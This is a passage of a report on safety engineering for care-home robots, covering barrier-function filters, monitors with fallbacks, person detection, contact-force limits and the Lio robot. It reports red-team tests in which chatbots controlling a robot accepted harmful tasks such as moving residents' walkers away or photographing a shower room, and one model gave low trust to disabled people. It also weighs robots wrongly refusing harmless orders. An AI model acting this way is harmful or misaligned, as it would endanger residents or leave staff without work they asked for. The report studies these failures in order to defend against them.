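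The filter therefore has to start earlier, and α determines when. With α at 1, it starts to slow this robot 0.8 m from the fence and never requires braking of more than 0.8 m/s². With α at 2, it starts only at 0.4 m and then requires 1.6 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the basic theory to robots with limited motors and brakes. One option is to define h as the distance that would remain after the robot had stopped. In the example, that value is already −0.06 m, which shows that the filter has started too late.

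The motion model can also be wrong. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem mathematically. If the robot always rolls 0.05 m/s faster than commanded and the controller keeps pushing forward, it settles about 5 cm past the fence when α is 1. A wider margin can compensate for this. A large position error is more dangerous, because if the estimate is wrong by half a metre and the filter allows for only 0.15 m, the robot can still be moving at 0.35 m/s when it reaches the real fence.

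### A monitor with a simple fallback

In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller operates the robot until a monitor detects an imminent safety violation. A switch then transfers control to a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this abrupt switch with filters that adjust commands gradually. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because tests and proofs done before installation cannot guarantee that a learning system will behave only as its designers anticipated.

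The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup brakes, and stopping from 0.8 m/s takes 0.56 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.08 m before the next check. With 0.15 m added for position error, the monitor must switch at least 0.79 m from the fence. A more cautious estimate would make the monitor switch earlier and leave the learned controller less room.

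Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a way to keep mobile robots safe using several backup controllers. While the robot is running, the system calculates the region from which a backup can recover, based on current conditions, and it can switch among the backups. In tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The design also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

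*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation. In systems of this type, the robot can always return to the most recent trajectory that passed the check. This could suit a care home, where the best response to a hazard in a doorway may be useless in a lift. But the check still relies on correctly predicting what the robot and the people around it will do.

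### What the proofs assume

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What can break it in a care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved actions | The controller picks only from the safe set | The robot knows its state, and each action runs as designed | A resident steps out mid-movement, or a cane falls between laser rays |
| Shield | The robot avoids states from which it could be forced into harm | The model includes every relevant movement of people and robot | A fall, a push, or a wheelchair that moves faster than the model allows |
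| Barrier function | h never drops below zero | Position and motion model are correct, and the brakes deliver what the filter demands | A position error in a plain corridor, a wet floor, or a resident leaning on the robot |
| Monitor and fallback | The backup takes over while it can still prevent a violation | The monitor detects danger in time, and the backup ends somewhere safe | A blocked escape route, or a fire while the robot stands in the corridor |

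All four designs also need a limit that engineers can write as a formula or a precise rule. Distance to a staircase is easy to define, but it is harder to define a rule against frightening someone, which may be the limit that Thomessen's resident with brittle bones needs most. An engineer could require the robot to stay 1.5 m away and move slowly, but the proof would cover only distance and speed, and the robot could still frighten her.

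*From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language model to turn instructions such as "move slowly near the crib" into constraints for a mobile robot. This would let a nurse set a limit without programming. But if the language model mistranslates an instruction, the robot's safety filter will enforce the wrong limit. The method also assumes that the surroundings don't move.

Another approach is to learn the filter. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters reduced collisions compared with no filter. When they worked from images, collision rates on two tasks were still between 46 and 72 per cent. A learned filter can handle limits that nobody knows how to write down, but it needs testing for the same reasons as the controller it supervises.

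### When every permitted action is unsafe

A robot may be able to obey either of two limits but not both together. Suppose a robot has its back to a staircase. The fence is 0.4 m behind the robot, and a resident 0.3 m in front is walking towards it at 0.8 m/s. With α at 1 for both limits, the distance to the resident may shrink at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s or faster. The fence limit caps its backward speed at 0.4 m/s, so no speed satisfies both limits.

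The proof doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to decide what the robot does. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) runs the learned controller's original command unfiltered and records the event. That may be acceptable in an experiment with a bottle on a table, but it is the wrong default near a resident, because it removes the filter in the situations that are hardest to handle. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a term that allows a constraint to be relaxed. A care robot would need a ranking of which constraints to relax first. In the staircase example, the fence should probably take priority, because a robot that falls down the stairs could injure several people. The robot would then stand still and allow a light contact, if tests have shown that the contact is tolerable.

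By the shield's definition, stopping is a safe fallback only if the robot can stay stopped safely whatever happens next. Designers often choose it because a stationary robot obeys every speed limit, but stopping is unsafe when a feeding robot freezes with a spoon in a resident's mouth, when a robot halts abruptly in front of a resident who is following it with a walker, or when it blocks a corridor during a fire. A care robot therefore needs several verified fallbacks, such as withdrawing the spoon slowly or moving to a parking bay, and a reliable way to choose among them.

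### Tests with vision-language-action models

Several recent experiments applied barrier filters to robot arms controlled by π0.5, a publicly released vision-language-action model. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated benchmark of 32 scenes in which household objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. Their filter encloses the gripper and the obstacle in separate ellipsoids and keeps them apart. Agarwal extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked moving objects. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protected the whole arm and whatever it was holding.

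| Study | Collision-free runs in simulation, unfiltered → filtered | Tasks completed in simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | Two tasks shown on video, no rates |
| Agarwal, moving objects | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | Arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | Demonstrations with a person interfering, no rates |

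The scenes and definitions of a collision differ between rows, so the rows can't be ranked fairly. The hardware evidence is also limited. There were 3 contacts in 16 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 46 per cent for the true contact rate.

Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. Almost a third of their filtered runs still included a collision. The software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size, and parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover also hit things. In 6 of 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model misnamed the hazard, and the filter protected a different object.

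Movement makes this worse. When Agarwal's obstacle moved 50 mm from its stored position and the filter didn't track it, only 27.6 per cent of the protection remained. Wilkinson and colleagues updated their map of the surroundings more than 60 times a second, but accept that an obstacle can still move too fast for their sensors or for the arm. They used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to observe a fixed arm. A mobile robot in a bedroom has to carry its sensors, so it would have fewer angles from which to spot a hand behind a blanket.

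Filtered robots may also avoid the obstacle but not finish the task. On one group of Wilkinson and colleagues' tasks, completions fell from 49.5 to 39 per cent with the filter, although completions without a collision rose from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent. *VLA-Stem* (2026) likewise found that fewer collisions don't necessarily mean more completed tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, one reason is that the filter can push the arm to heights that rarely appear in the training data, where the model may behave erratically.

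Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, changed the demonstrations to deal with this. They kept the total number the same but replaced some repetitions of the usual path with curved paths and paths to the left or right, so that the model had some experience of the places a filter might push it to. On a real arm, the rate of tasks completed safely rose from zero to as much as 90 per cent. This matters for care because when a robot safely gives up on bringing a drink, a nurse has to make an extra trip.

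None of these filter experiments tested a robot driving among frail people. Collisions fell substantially in every simulation, which supports putting a filter on a learned controller, but the mathematical guarantee is not the same as a measured collision rate of zero.

### Controlling updates after installation

A barrier filter's proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the manufacturer can update the controller without redoing the proof, as long as the filter and everything it relies on stay the same. But a new map, a different person detector or worn brakes can invalidate the proof even if the controller hasn't changed. The manufacturer needs to record the versions of all these parts together.

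The simplest control is to freeze the model, so that the robot collects data but doesn't learn from it on site. Even then, other changes can alter the robot's behaviour. Agarwal made π0.5 faster by trimming its input and halving the number of calculation steps, without changing what it had learned. In one test with a moving obstacle, this cut the rate of collision-free task completion by 3.5 percentage points with the filter on, but made no significant difference with it off. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem, so a manufacturer has to test the model and the filter together.

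*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller keep learning. In traditional Simplex, once the backup controller takes over, it stays in control permanently. The neural version can return control to the learned controller, and retrains it after a command that could have been unsafe. This corrects the controller where it performed badly, while the monitor continues to enforce its limits. But retraining could also change behaviour the monitor doesn't check, such as how often the robot enters a room where a resident is asleep.

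A staged release falls between these two approaches. The manufacturer trains a new version off-site and tests it on recorded situations, including every case in which the filter intervened. The new version can then run on the robot without controlling the motors, so engineers can compare its commands with those of the old version. After that, one robot uses it with staff nearby before the others get it. This is an ordinary engineering precaution, and none of the experiments above tested it in a care home.

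By the same rule of thumb as for injury-free days, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 approaches to a staircase without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version fails on fewer than one in 1,000. At 100 approaches a day, the test takes a month, so a robot that updates itself every week would never finish it. The manufacturer could release updates less often, or limit what the robot can learn on site. For example, the robot might adjust how far it stays from a resident, but only between 1 and 2 m.

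If an update causes trouble, the home needs a way to restore the last approved version, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend. The old controller needs compatible settings and a current map, and the robot should switch to it only while docked. A rise in the number of commands the filter alters could be a useful warning, but the layout of the scene also affects that number. In Agarwal's tests, layout mattered more than the model's configuration, and the filter corrected about a quarter of the control steps whichever configuration was running. Engineers should therefore compare versions in the same corridor at similar times of day. Otherwise, they may blame the software for a change caused by an obstacle such as a newly parked hoist.

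## Software tests: recognising residents and refusing unsafe commands

Limits on speed and distance near people depend only on detecting a person, so they protect visitors and strangers as well as residents. The robot must identify a person to apply personal rules, such as whom to guide to lunch, whose room it may enter and whom it should keep away from. Classification falls between detection and identification. For example, the robot can recognise that somebody is using a walker and give them more room without identifying them.

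A good score on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee a good score on another. For example, a robot that detects a resident can stop in time even if it mistakes her for her neighbour, but a stored image of her face won't help if the robot never detects her.

### People with walkers, wheelchairs and crutches

*Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test from a hospital project at the University of Freiburg. The researchers used a robot with a camera 1 m above the floor to collect more than 17,000 images in a faculty building and a hospital in Frankfurt. They trained a neural network to sort people into five categories: pedestrians, wheelchair users, wheelchair users with someone pushing them, people on crutches and people with walkers. For privacy, the network used only depth images, which record the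 distance to each point but not its colour.

The detector's mean average precision was 65 per cent, and scores for single categories ranged from 39.5 to 89.6 per cent. The measure reflects both missed people and false alarms, so it is not the chance that the robot notices somebody. Each category's score is the average share of detections that are correct as the researchers lower the threshold for reporting a person. A detection counts as correct only if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of the total area they cover.

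The network classed 31.7 per cent of walker users as pedestrians. It also classed 23.8 per cent of people on crutches as pedestrians and another 26.8 per cent as people pushing a wheelchair. It still detected all these people, so a rule that slows the robot near anyone would have worked, but a rule that slows it only near mobility aids would have failed for almost a third of walker users.

The researchers also had the robot guide visitors to an office, pedestrians by the stairs and everyone else by the lift. The robot set off only once four seconds had passed and its confidence in the visitor's category exceeded 90 per cent. It chose correctly in all 13 runs. But the visitors came from the researchers' own laboratory. And after 13 successes, the true failure rate could be as high as one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. In a care home, one failure could lead a resident with a walker to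 a staircase. It would be safer to take everybody to the lift unless they ask for the stairs.

Training data for walkers can be scarce. *DROW* (2016), a dataset from a robot with a laser scanner about 37 cm above the floor, contains 22,020 labelled wheelchairs but only 2,847 labelled walkers. Its makers think they missed a few mobility aids when labelling, so some correct detections may count as false alarms.

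Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, compared seven detectors on more than 28,000 outdoor images. They used nine categories, including people resting with a walker and people pushing an empty wheelchair. The best mean average precision was 49.5 per cent, which is lower than the Freiburg result but not directly comparable, because it also averages over stricter overlap requirements. At the overlap that Vasquez and colleagues required, the best score was 73.9 per cent. This doesn't prove progress, because the images and categories differ. The detector that achieved it, Faster R-CNN, also dates from 2015 and is closely related to the Freiburg network.

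The best mean recall in *PMMA* was 64.7 per cent. Recall is the share of people the software finds, but this figure is an average over different overlap requirements, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed a third of the people. The team recorded all the images on one day in a parking lot, using a camera on a 4 m pole and graduate students who played the users of mobility aids. A stooped resident who drags one foot moves differently from a student with a walker, and a robot's camera films her from much lower.

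Some software detects people and mobility aids separately and then pairs them by distance. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of 5,819 images built for this method. In a dining room where residents park their walkers in a row, such software might pair a walker with the nurse standing beside it.

Person detectors can also miss some groups more often than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which detectors more often missed children, women and people with darker skin, but it doesn't give the rates. Most care-home residents are women, so a home should ask the manufacturer for error rates by sex, skin tone and age as well as the average. A depth camera may reduce differences due to skin tone, but not those due to height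 or posture.

### People lying down or partly hidden

Trolleys, hoists and other people often hide part of a resident from a robot. Vasquez and colleagues made a second test set of four recordings in which they also labelled hidden people. The network found 64.8 per cent of the people when working from one image at a time.

The researchers then added tracking. The software uses each person's last position and speed to predict where she will be in the next image, and keeps predicting for a while after she disappears from view. This raised recall to 73.3 per cent. But the prediction assumes she keeps walking at the same speed, which is wrong if she sits down or falls over behind a trolley. In one recording, somebody walked in front of a person on crutches. The software kept track of the hidden person but gradually changed that person's label to "pedestrian".

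The score was highest for people within 5 m but dropped notably at very short range, where the robot is closest to a collision. At that range, the robot needs a bumper or scanner that reacts to any object.

A person on the floor is a particular problem for this design. The software deletes the floor points, groups the remaining points into clusters, and searches each cluster using boxes shaped for people who are upright or in a wheelchair. It has no box shape or category for someone lying down, and it might delete a thin blanket along with the floor. It also counts at most one person per cluster, so it may count a nurse with her arm around a resident as one person.

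A laser may not solve this, because a scanner mounted at 37 cm, as in *DROW*, would pass over most people lying flat on their backs. To handle Thomessen's case of a resident lying in its path, the robot needs a low sensor that stops it for any object, whether or not the software recognises a person. The manufacturer can test this with a life-size dummy lying on its side, under a duvet with one arm showing, or half behind a bed.

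### What error rates mean in daily use

A robot that identifies people correctly 98 per cent of the time and has 200 encounters a day would make about four errors a day, or nearly 1,500 a year. If the errors occurred at random, fewer than one day in 50 would pass without one.

Recognition errors may not occur at random. If 50 residents each meet the robot four times a day, a robot that always recognises 49 of them and never recognises the fiftieth is right 98 per cent of the time, but all four daily errors affect the same resident.

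Misidentifying someone can also be worse than failing to recognise them. Identification software typically calculates how similar a face is to each one on file. If the best match falls below a threshold, the robot treats the person as unknown. Raising the threshold might replace four wrong names a day with one wrong name and 15 unknowns. Accuracy would drop from 98 to 92 per cent, but the robot would be safer if it had strict rules for unknown people. The threshold also matters for visitors and agency nurses whose faces are not on file, because any name the robot gives them is wrong.

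Detection software runs many times a second, which can make it seem more reliable than it is. If it finds a person in 95 per cent of images, the chance of missing her five times in a row appears to be

0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

The Freiburg camera takes 15 images a second, so five misses in a row last a third of a second, during which a robot moving at 0.8 m/s travels 27 cm. Even by this calculation, five such misses would happen about once every 60 hours with someone constantly in view.

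The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but a resident under a grey blanket looks much the same a fifteenth of a second later. Suppose the software finds 19 out of 20 residents in every image and never finds the twentieth. Recall is still 95 per cent, but the chance of missing a randomly chosen resident five times in a row, or even 100 times, is 1 in 20. For five misses, that is 160,000 times higher than if they were independent.

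The Freiburg results suggest that the network's misses cluster in consecutive images. If the misses had been isolated, tracking should have filled most of the gaps, but it recovered only about a quarter of them. A manufacturer should therefore report how long the software failed to detect each test person, as well as the average recall.

At 15 images a second, software that wrongly detects a person in one image out of 10,000 would also raise a false alarm about every 11 minutes. Requiring several detections in a row can reduce false alarms, but the software then reacts more slowly to real people and may still repeatedly mistake a coat stand for a person. A rate per image is hard for a care home to interpret, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms per day.

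### Strict rules for unknown people

The software will make mistakes, so the robot's limits have to protect people despite them. The robot should apply the strictest limits to anyone it cannot identify, and it should never loosen a limit that prevents collisions because it has identified someone. Collision limits are therefore the same for everybody, and the manufacturer has to set them for the frailest resident.

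Suppose a robot passes nurses at 0.8 m/s and everyone else at 0.3 m/s. Whenever it mistakes a resident for a nurse, it passes the resident at more than two and a half times the intended speed. A single limit of 0.3 m/s removes that danger, but the robot takes 133 seconds instead of 50 to travel 40 m. The delay is smaller if the robot slows down only when someone is near.

The software can calculate a speed limit for each thing it detects, such as an obstacle, a person or a walker, and pass the lowest limit to the safety filter. Detecting a walker can then slow the robot further, but failing to detect one never raises the limit that applies around any person.

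Residents' preferences can still affect the distance the robot keeps. It might stay 1 m from a resident who enjoys its company and 2 m from everyone else, as long as its speed at 1 m is safe for anyone.

When a request needs permission, the strictest default is usually to refuse it. The robot shouldn't enter a private room or hand over medicine at the request of someone it doesn't recognise. Rules about keeping away from a resident are harder to protect from recognition errors. If a resident is afraid of the robot and it mistakes her for a neighbour who likes it, it will approach her. A keep-out zone around her room, or a rule that the robot approaches nobody without an invitation, doesn't depend on recognising her face. The robot should also raise the alarm for anyone it finds on the floor, whether or not it recognises them.

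Strict defaults also allow residents to refuse face recognition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call for processing on the device, short storage periods and visible consent controls. With these safeguards, the robot cannot identify a resident who declines, and engineers cannot use deleted images to investigate why it confused two people. A resident with dementia may be unable to give informed consent, but the same collision limits protect her whether or not she can consent.

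### Asking a robot to take away a walker

A robot that identifies the speaker correctly may still receive an order it should refuse. Azeem and colleagues tested whether four chatbots available in December 2023 would reject such orders. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, received accurate descriptions of its surroundings and could talk to people. They then asked it to rate ordinary chores and 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and to say how difficult each would be. In a separate run, they asked only about difficulty and counted any harmful task rated feasible as a failure.

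| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| CoPilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission by moving the aids into a corner. CoPilot accepted no other harmful task.

The models' responses depended on the wording of the prompt. All four models rejected "sexual predation" when the prompt named it, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat agreed to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Like the shower-room prompt, a carer's instructions will usually describe objects and actions without saying whether the task is harmful.

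Moving walkers into a corner may be a routine chore in a care home. A nurse might ask the robot to clear them from the aisle after everyone sits down to lunch, and refusing could leave a trip hazard. But a resident who wants to get up needs her walker within reach. Azeem and colleagues consider moving a walker acceptable if its owner has given permission, so the robot should first ask the owner. If it cannot tell who that is, it should ask staff.

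Refusing too many harmless orders is also a problem, because staff may get used to overriding the robot. Suppose staff give a robot 100 orders a day, one of them dangerous. If the robot refuses 90 per cent of dangerous orders and 2 per cent of harmless ones, it carries out a dangerous order about every ten days, and roughly two out of three of its refusals are wrong. In the study, ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted the most harmful tasks and were the only two chatbots that never wrongly rejected an ordinary one.

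Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe if it fails even once, as an engineer would ground an aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. That is a reasonable standard for approval, but the results don't show how often a chatbot would fail, because each chatbot answered each version of the prompt only once. No robot carried out the tasks either.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) described robots powered by popular AI models as "currently unsafe" for general-purpose use. The chatbots were nearly two years old by then. The study supports that conclusion for the four systems it tested, but it cannot show how later models would respond.

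In another part of the study, Azeem and colleagues tested how personal details in a prompt affected two language models. A GPT-3.5 model assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people in a shared manufacturing task. If a care robot used such a model to decide whose requests to follow, it might ignore a blind resident. The identification software should therefore pass on only the rule that applies, such as "knock before entering", not the diagnosis.

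### Hazards in harmless requests

Refusal tests with robot planners have also given poor results. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports on SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in which language models planned a robot's actions. Even the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10 per cent of openly hazardous tasks. AgentSafe, a test with 9,900 instructions, scores perception, planning and execution separately, which helps engineers find out whether a robot failed to notice a hazard or noticed it and carried on.

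A harmless request can still lead to danger. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) refers to IS-Bench, a test with neutral household instructions in which hazards develop as the robot works. To succeed, the robot has to deal with the hazard and finish the task safely, not just halt. If a resident asks for tea but is asleep when the robot returns, putting a hot cup beside her elbow could scald her. The robot could instead leave it out of her reach and tell a carer.

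Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models judge physical hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions created from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The researchers also had AI models write rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations, and found that automatically amending the rules could improve the models' scores. A language model can still misapply a written rule, so such rules don't replace a safety filter on the motors.

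The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests models on images and videos. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used injury reports and operating limits to generate realistic scenes that change from safe to unsafe, then tested whether models recognised the danger and intervened. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model identified a risk of electric shock and calculated that the last chance to intervene was at 3.5 seconds. In care, too, a warning about a fall is of little use once the resident has fallen. But the videos are synthetic, and a model that does well on them may do worse in a real, dimly lit bedroom.

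The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to other software. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Asking for help is especially useful in a care home, where the robot may need to ask a resident before moving their walker.

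Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google developed the model and ran the comparison itself, so an independent test would be more convincing. A manufacturer could also repeat the 31 harmful requests many times with the model it plans to use, adding requests from its own care homes.

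Hansen and Xu also tested whether ER 2 could find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s that reacted to a person 0.96 seconds late would travel another 77 cm before it began to brake. Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop when people enter the robot's working area as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care robot therefore needs a separate protective stop that works even if the language model reacts late or not at all.

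## Contact tests and safety standards: stopping, force and certification

A protective stop should halt the robot before it reaches a resident. If it fails, the contact has to be too gentle to hurt her or knock her over. Testers can measure much of this without residents, using a tape measure, a dummy and an instrument that records force.

### Stopping distance

To measure stopping distance, testers load the robot to its limit, drive it at full speed and put an obstacle in its path. They measure from where the robot was when the obstacle appeared, not from where the brakes engaged, so that the result includes the distance travelled during the reaction time. The longest distance matters more than the average, so they repeat the test with worn brakes, on a wet floor and down a ramp. They should also vary the obstacle, because a cane or a foot under a blanket is harder to detect than a cardboard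 box.

A bumper reacts only on contact, so the robot keeps pushing against the person for its whole stopping distance. With the delay and braking from the drop-sensor example, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s travels another 6 cm after touching the resident. At 0.8 m/s it travels another 36 cm, which is enough to push her feet from under her. Harder braking shortens the push but can spill hot drinks or tip the robot forward.

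### Impact and pinching

Testers often measure contact with a plate mounted on a spring, with a soft layer on the front to imitate skin and muscle. A sensor records the total force, and a pressure-sensitive film shows how the force is spread. Both measurements are necessary because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A robot that pushes with 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg, through 10 cm² of flat panel exerts 10 N/cm². If the corner of a tray touches first, over 0.5 cm², the same push exerts 200 N/cm².

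*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* distinguishes impacts from pinching, and a robot has to be safe in both. In an impact, the person can move away, and the peak force depends mainly on speed, mass and padding. A simple estimate is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the speed at contact and k is the combined stiffness of the padding and the flesh. The term μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. For a 75 kg robot and a 50 kg resident, μ is 30 kg. The table uses two assumed values for stiffness.

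| Contact surface | Force at 0.3 m/s | Force at 1 m/s | Compression at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, 25 N/mm | about 260 N | about 870 N | 3.5 cm |
| Soft, 5 N/mm | about 120 N | about 390 N | 7.7 cm |

The estimate treats both bodies as solid blocks and assumes that the motors have stopped pushing, so it cannot replace a test. But it suggests that slowing down is more effective than padding. Cutting the speed from 1 to 0.3 m/s reduces the force by 70 per cent, while making the surface five times softer reduces it by 55 per cent. Soft padding also has to be thick, because at 1 m/s the soft surface and the flesh behind it have to compress by almost 8 cm in total. If they can't, the force rises sharply once the padding is fully compressed.

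In pinching, the person cannot move away, for instance because a robot arm has pressed her hand against a bed rail. Testers imitate this by fixing the instrument to a solid surface. Motor force matters more here than the robot's speed, and the contact may last until somebody intervenes. A robot that freezes when it detects the contact can keep pressing on the hand, so the test should continue after the robot stops, to check that it backs off or goes limp and that a carer can free the hand.

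### Where the contact limits come from

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists limits for 29 places on the body, meant to keep any contact from becoming painful.

Some of these limits come from a project that DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, completed in 2014. Researchers pressed an automatic probe against 29 body sites on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), each person pushed a button when the pressure became painful, and specific values from the range of results then went into the documents on collaborative robots. The choice of value matters because contact at any limit above the lowest recorded threshold would have hurt at least one volunteer.

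The limits for impacts have a weaker basis. To set the first reference limits, researchers searched the literature and databases for injury data (DGUV, *Medical/biomechanical requirements*). *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they rely on unverified data from a literature survey. In a later project, DGUV (2019) set out to determine limits for both impacts and pinching using probes of different shapes, since the pain threshold also depends on the size and shape of the contact area.

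None of DGUV's 100 volunteers was older than 66. DGUV describes them as representative, which may be true of a factory's workforce. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes a later trial that excluded people over 59 and those with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, and diseases of the nerves, muscles or bones. Such rules are sensible for an experiment that deliberately causes pain, but they exclude many of the people a care robot will meet.

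Pain is a useful warning in healthy adults because it usually comes before injury. Frail skin, however, may tear before the contact hurts, particularly if the robot rubs sideways, which an instrument that measures only direct pressure would not detect. A resident with nerve damage may feel nothing, and one with dementia may not tell anyone that she is hurt. Osteoporosis can cause bones to break under loads that healthy bones withstand, and a healthy volunteer's pain threshold cannot be used to predict the load at which weakened bones will break.

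Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, that the limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply to people who deliberately work with a robot in a shared space. The limits generally don't cover chance contact with bystanders, such as a resident whom a delivery robot bumps in a corridor.

Manufacturers can use the published limits as a ceiling, because a contact that hurts a healthy 30-year-old is clearly too hard for a frail resident. But the limits don't establish what would be safe for that resident. A manufacturer that halves them for care homes is making a cautious judgement, and should say so instead of presenting the result as a measured threshold.

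### When a light push is enough

A push can make someone fall without causing any pain. Consider a 50 kg resident whose centre of mass is 5 cm in front of her heels. If she stays rigid and cannot step back, a steady horizontal push at a height of 1 m topples her backwards once it exceeds

50 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.05 m ÷ 1 m ≈ 25 N

This force is about the weight of a 2.5 kg bag of potatoes, and a fifth of the force from the soft, slow impact in the table. Most people would step back and recover. A resident who can't is in danger from contacts that would easily pass a pain-based test.

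The duration of the push matters as well as its peak force, because a very short knock may end before the resident has moved far enough to lose her balance. Testers would therefore need to record force over time and use a dummy that tips as easily as an unsteady person. They should also have the robot nudge a walker with weight on its handles, because a resident can fall if the robot pushes her walker aside, even if it never touches her. A leg-shaped force instrument won't reveal that risk.

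### Lio: a soft cover and few measurements

Lio is a wheeled robot with a large arm, made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Mišeikis, Caroni and colleagues (2020) report in *Lio* that seven health care institutions in Germany and Switzerland had used the robot for jobs such as carrying post and laboratory samples, reminding residents of activities and leading simple exercises. All the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

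Padded artificial leather covers most of Lio, which has a top speed of 1 m/s. Laser scanners and distance sensors detect obstacles, and four downward-facing sensors detect stairs. Four bumpers stop the robot on contact. The control software limits the arm's speed, acceleration and force, and in one mode the arm gives way when someone pushes it.

The engineers also programmed Lio's head, at the end of its arm, to stay within the outline of the base. This reduced the risk of hitting someone, but some people in wheelchairs could no longer reach the head, which users touch or push to give commands.

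Mišeikis and colleagues call Lio "intrinsically safe" and state that it complies with ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. Their paper gives no results for contact force, pressure, stopping distance or tip-over. It does give the size of the base, and Bendel (2020), in *Co-Robots as Care Robots*, gives the robot's weight as 75 kg. Together, these figures allow a rough check.

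With the reaction time and braking from the staircase example, Lio would need 0.8 m to stop from full speed. If only a bumper detected the resident, the robot would push her for about 0.55 m. To stop within 5 cm of touching her, it would have to brake at 10 m/s² or more. The base is 79 cm long, and if the robot's centre of mass is 60 cm above the floor, braking at about 6.5 m/s² would start to tip it forward. The bumpers alone therefore cannot prevent a long push at full speed, so Lio has to detect people early and slow down near them.

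Lio could also tip sideways if someone grabs it. Its base is 58 cm wide, so a steady sideways pull of roughly 180 N at a height of 1.2 m would tip it over, even if its wheels were at the edge of the base. The real figure is probably lower. A resident who stumbles and grabs the arm could pull that hard, and the robot might then fall on her. Testers can check how easily Lio tips by pulling on it at different heights, with its arm extended and its tray full.

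At one rehabilitation clinic, Lio drove about 42 km a month and completed 85.5 per cent of 186 planned deliveries between February and May 2020. The 27 or so failures mostly involved faulty sensors, charging or the network. Mišeikis and colleagues also mention errors in which the robot did not detect that someone had pressed the emergency stop. They don't specify whether the robot kept moving, which would be dangerous, or whether only its software kept planning after the button had disabled the motors.

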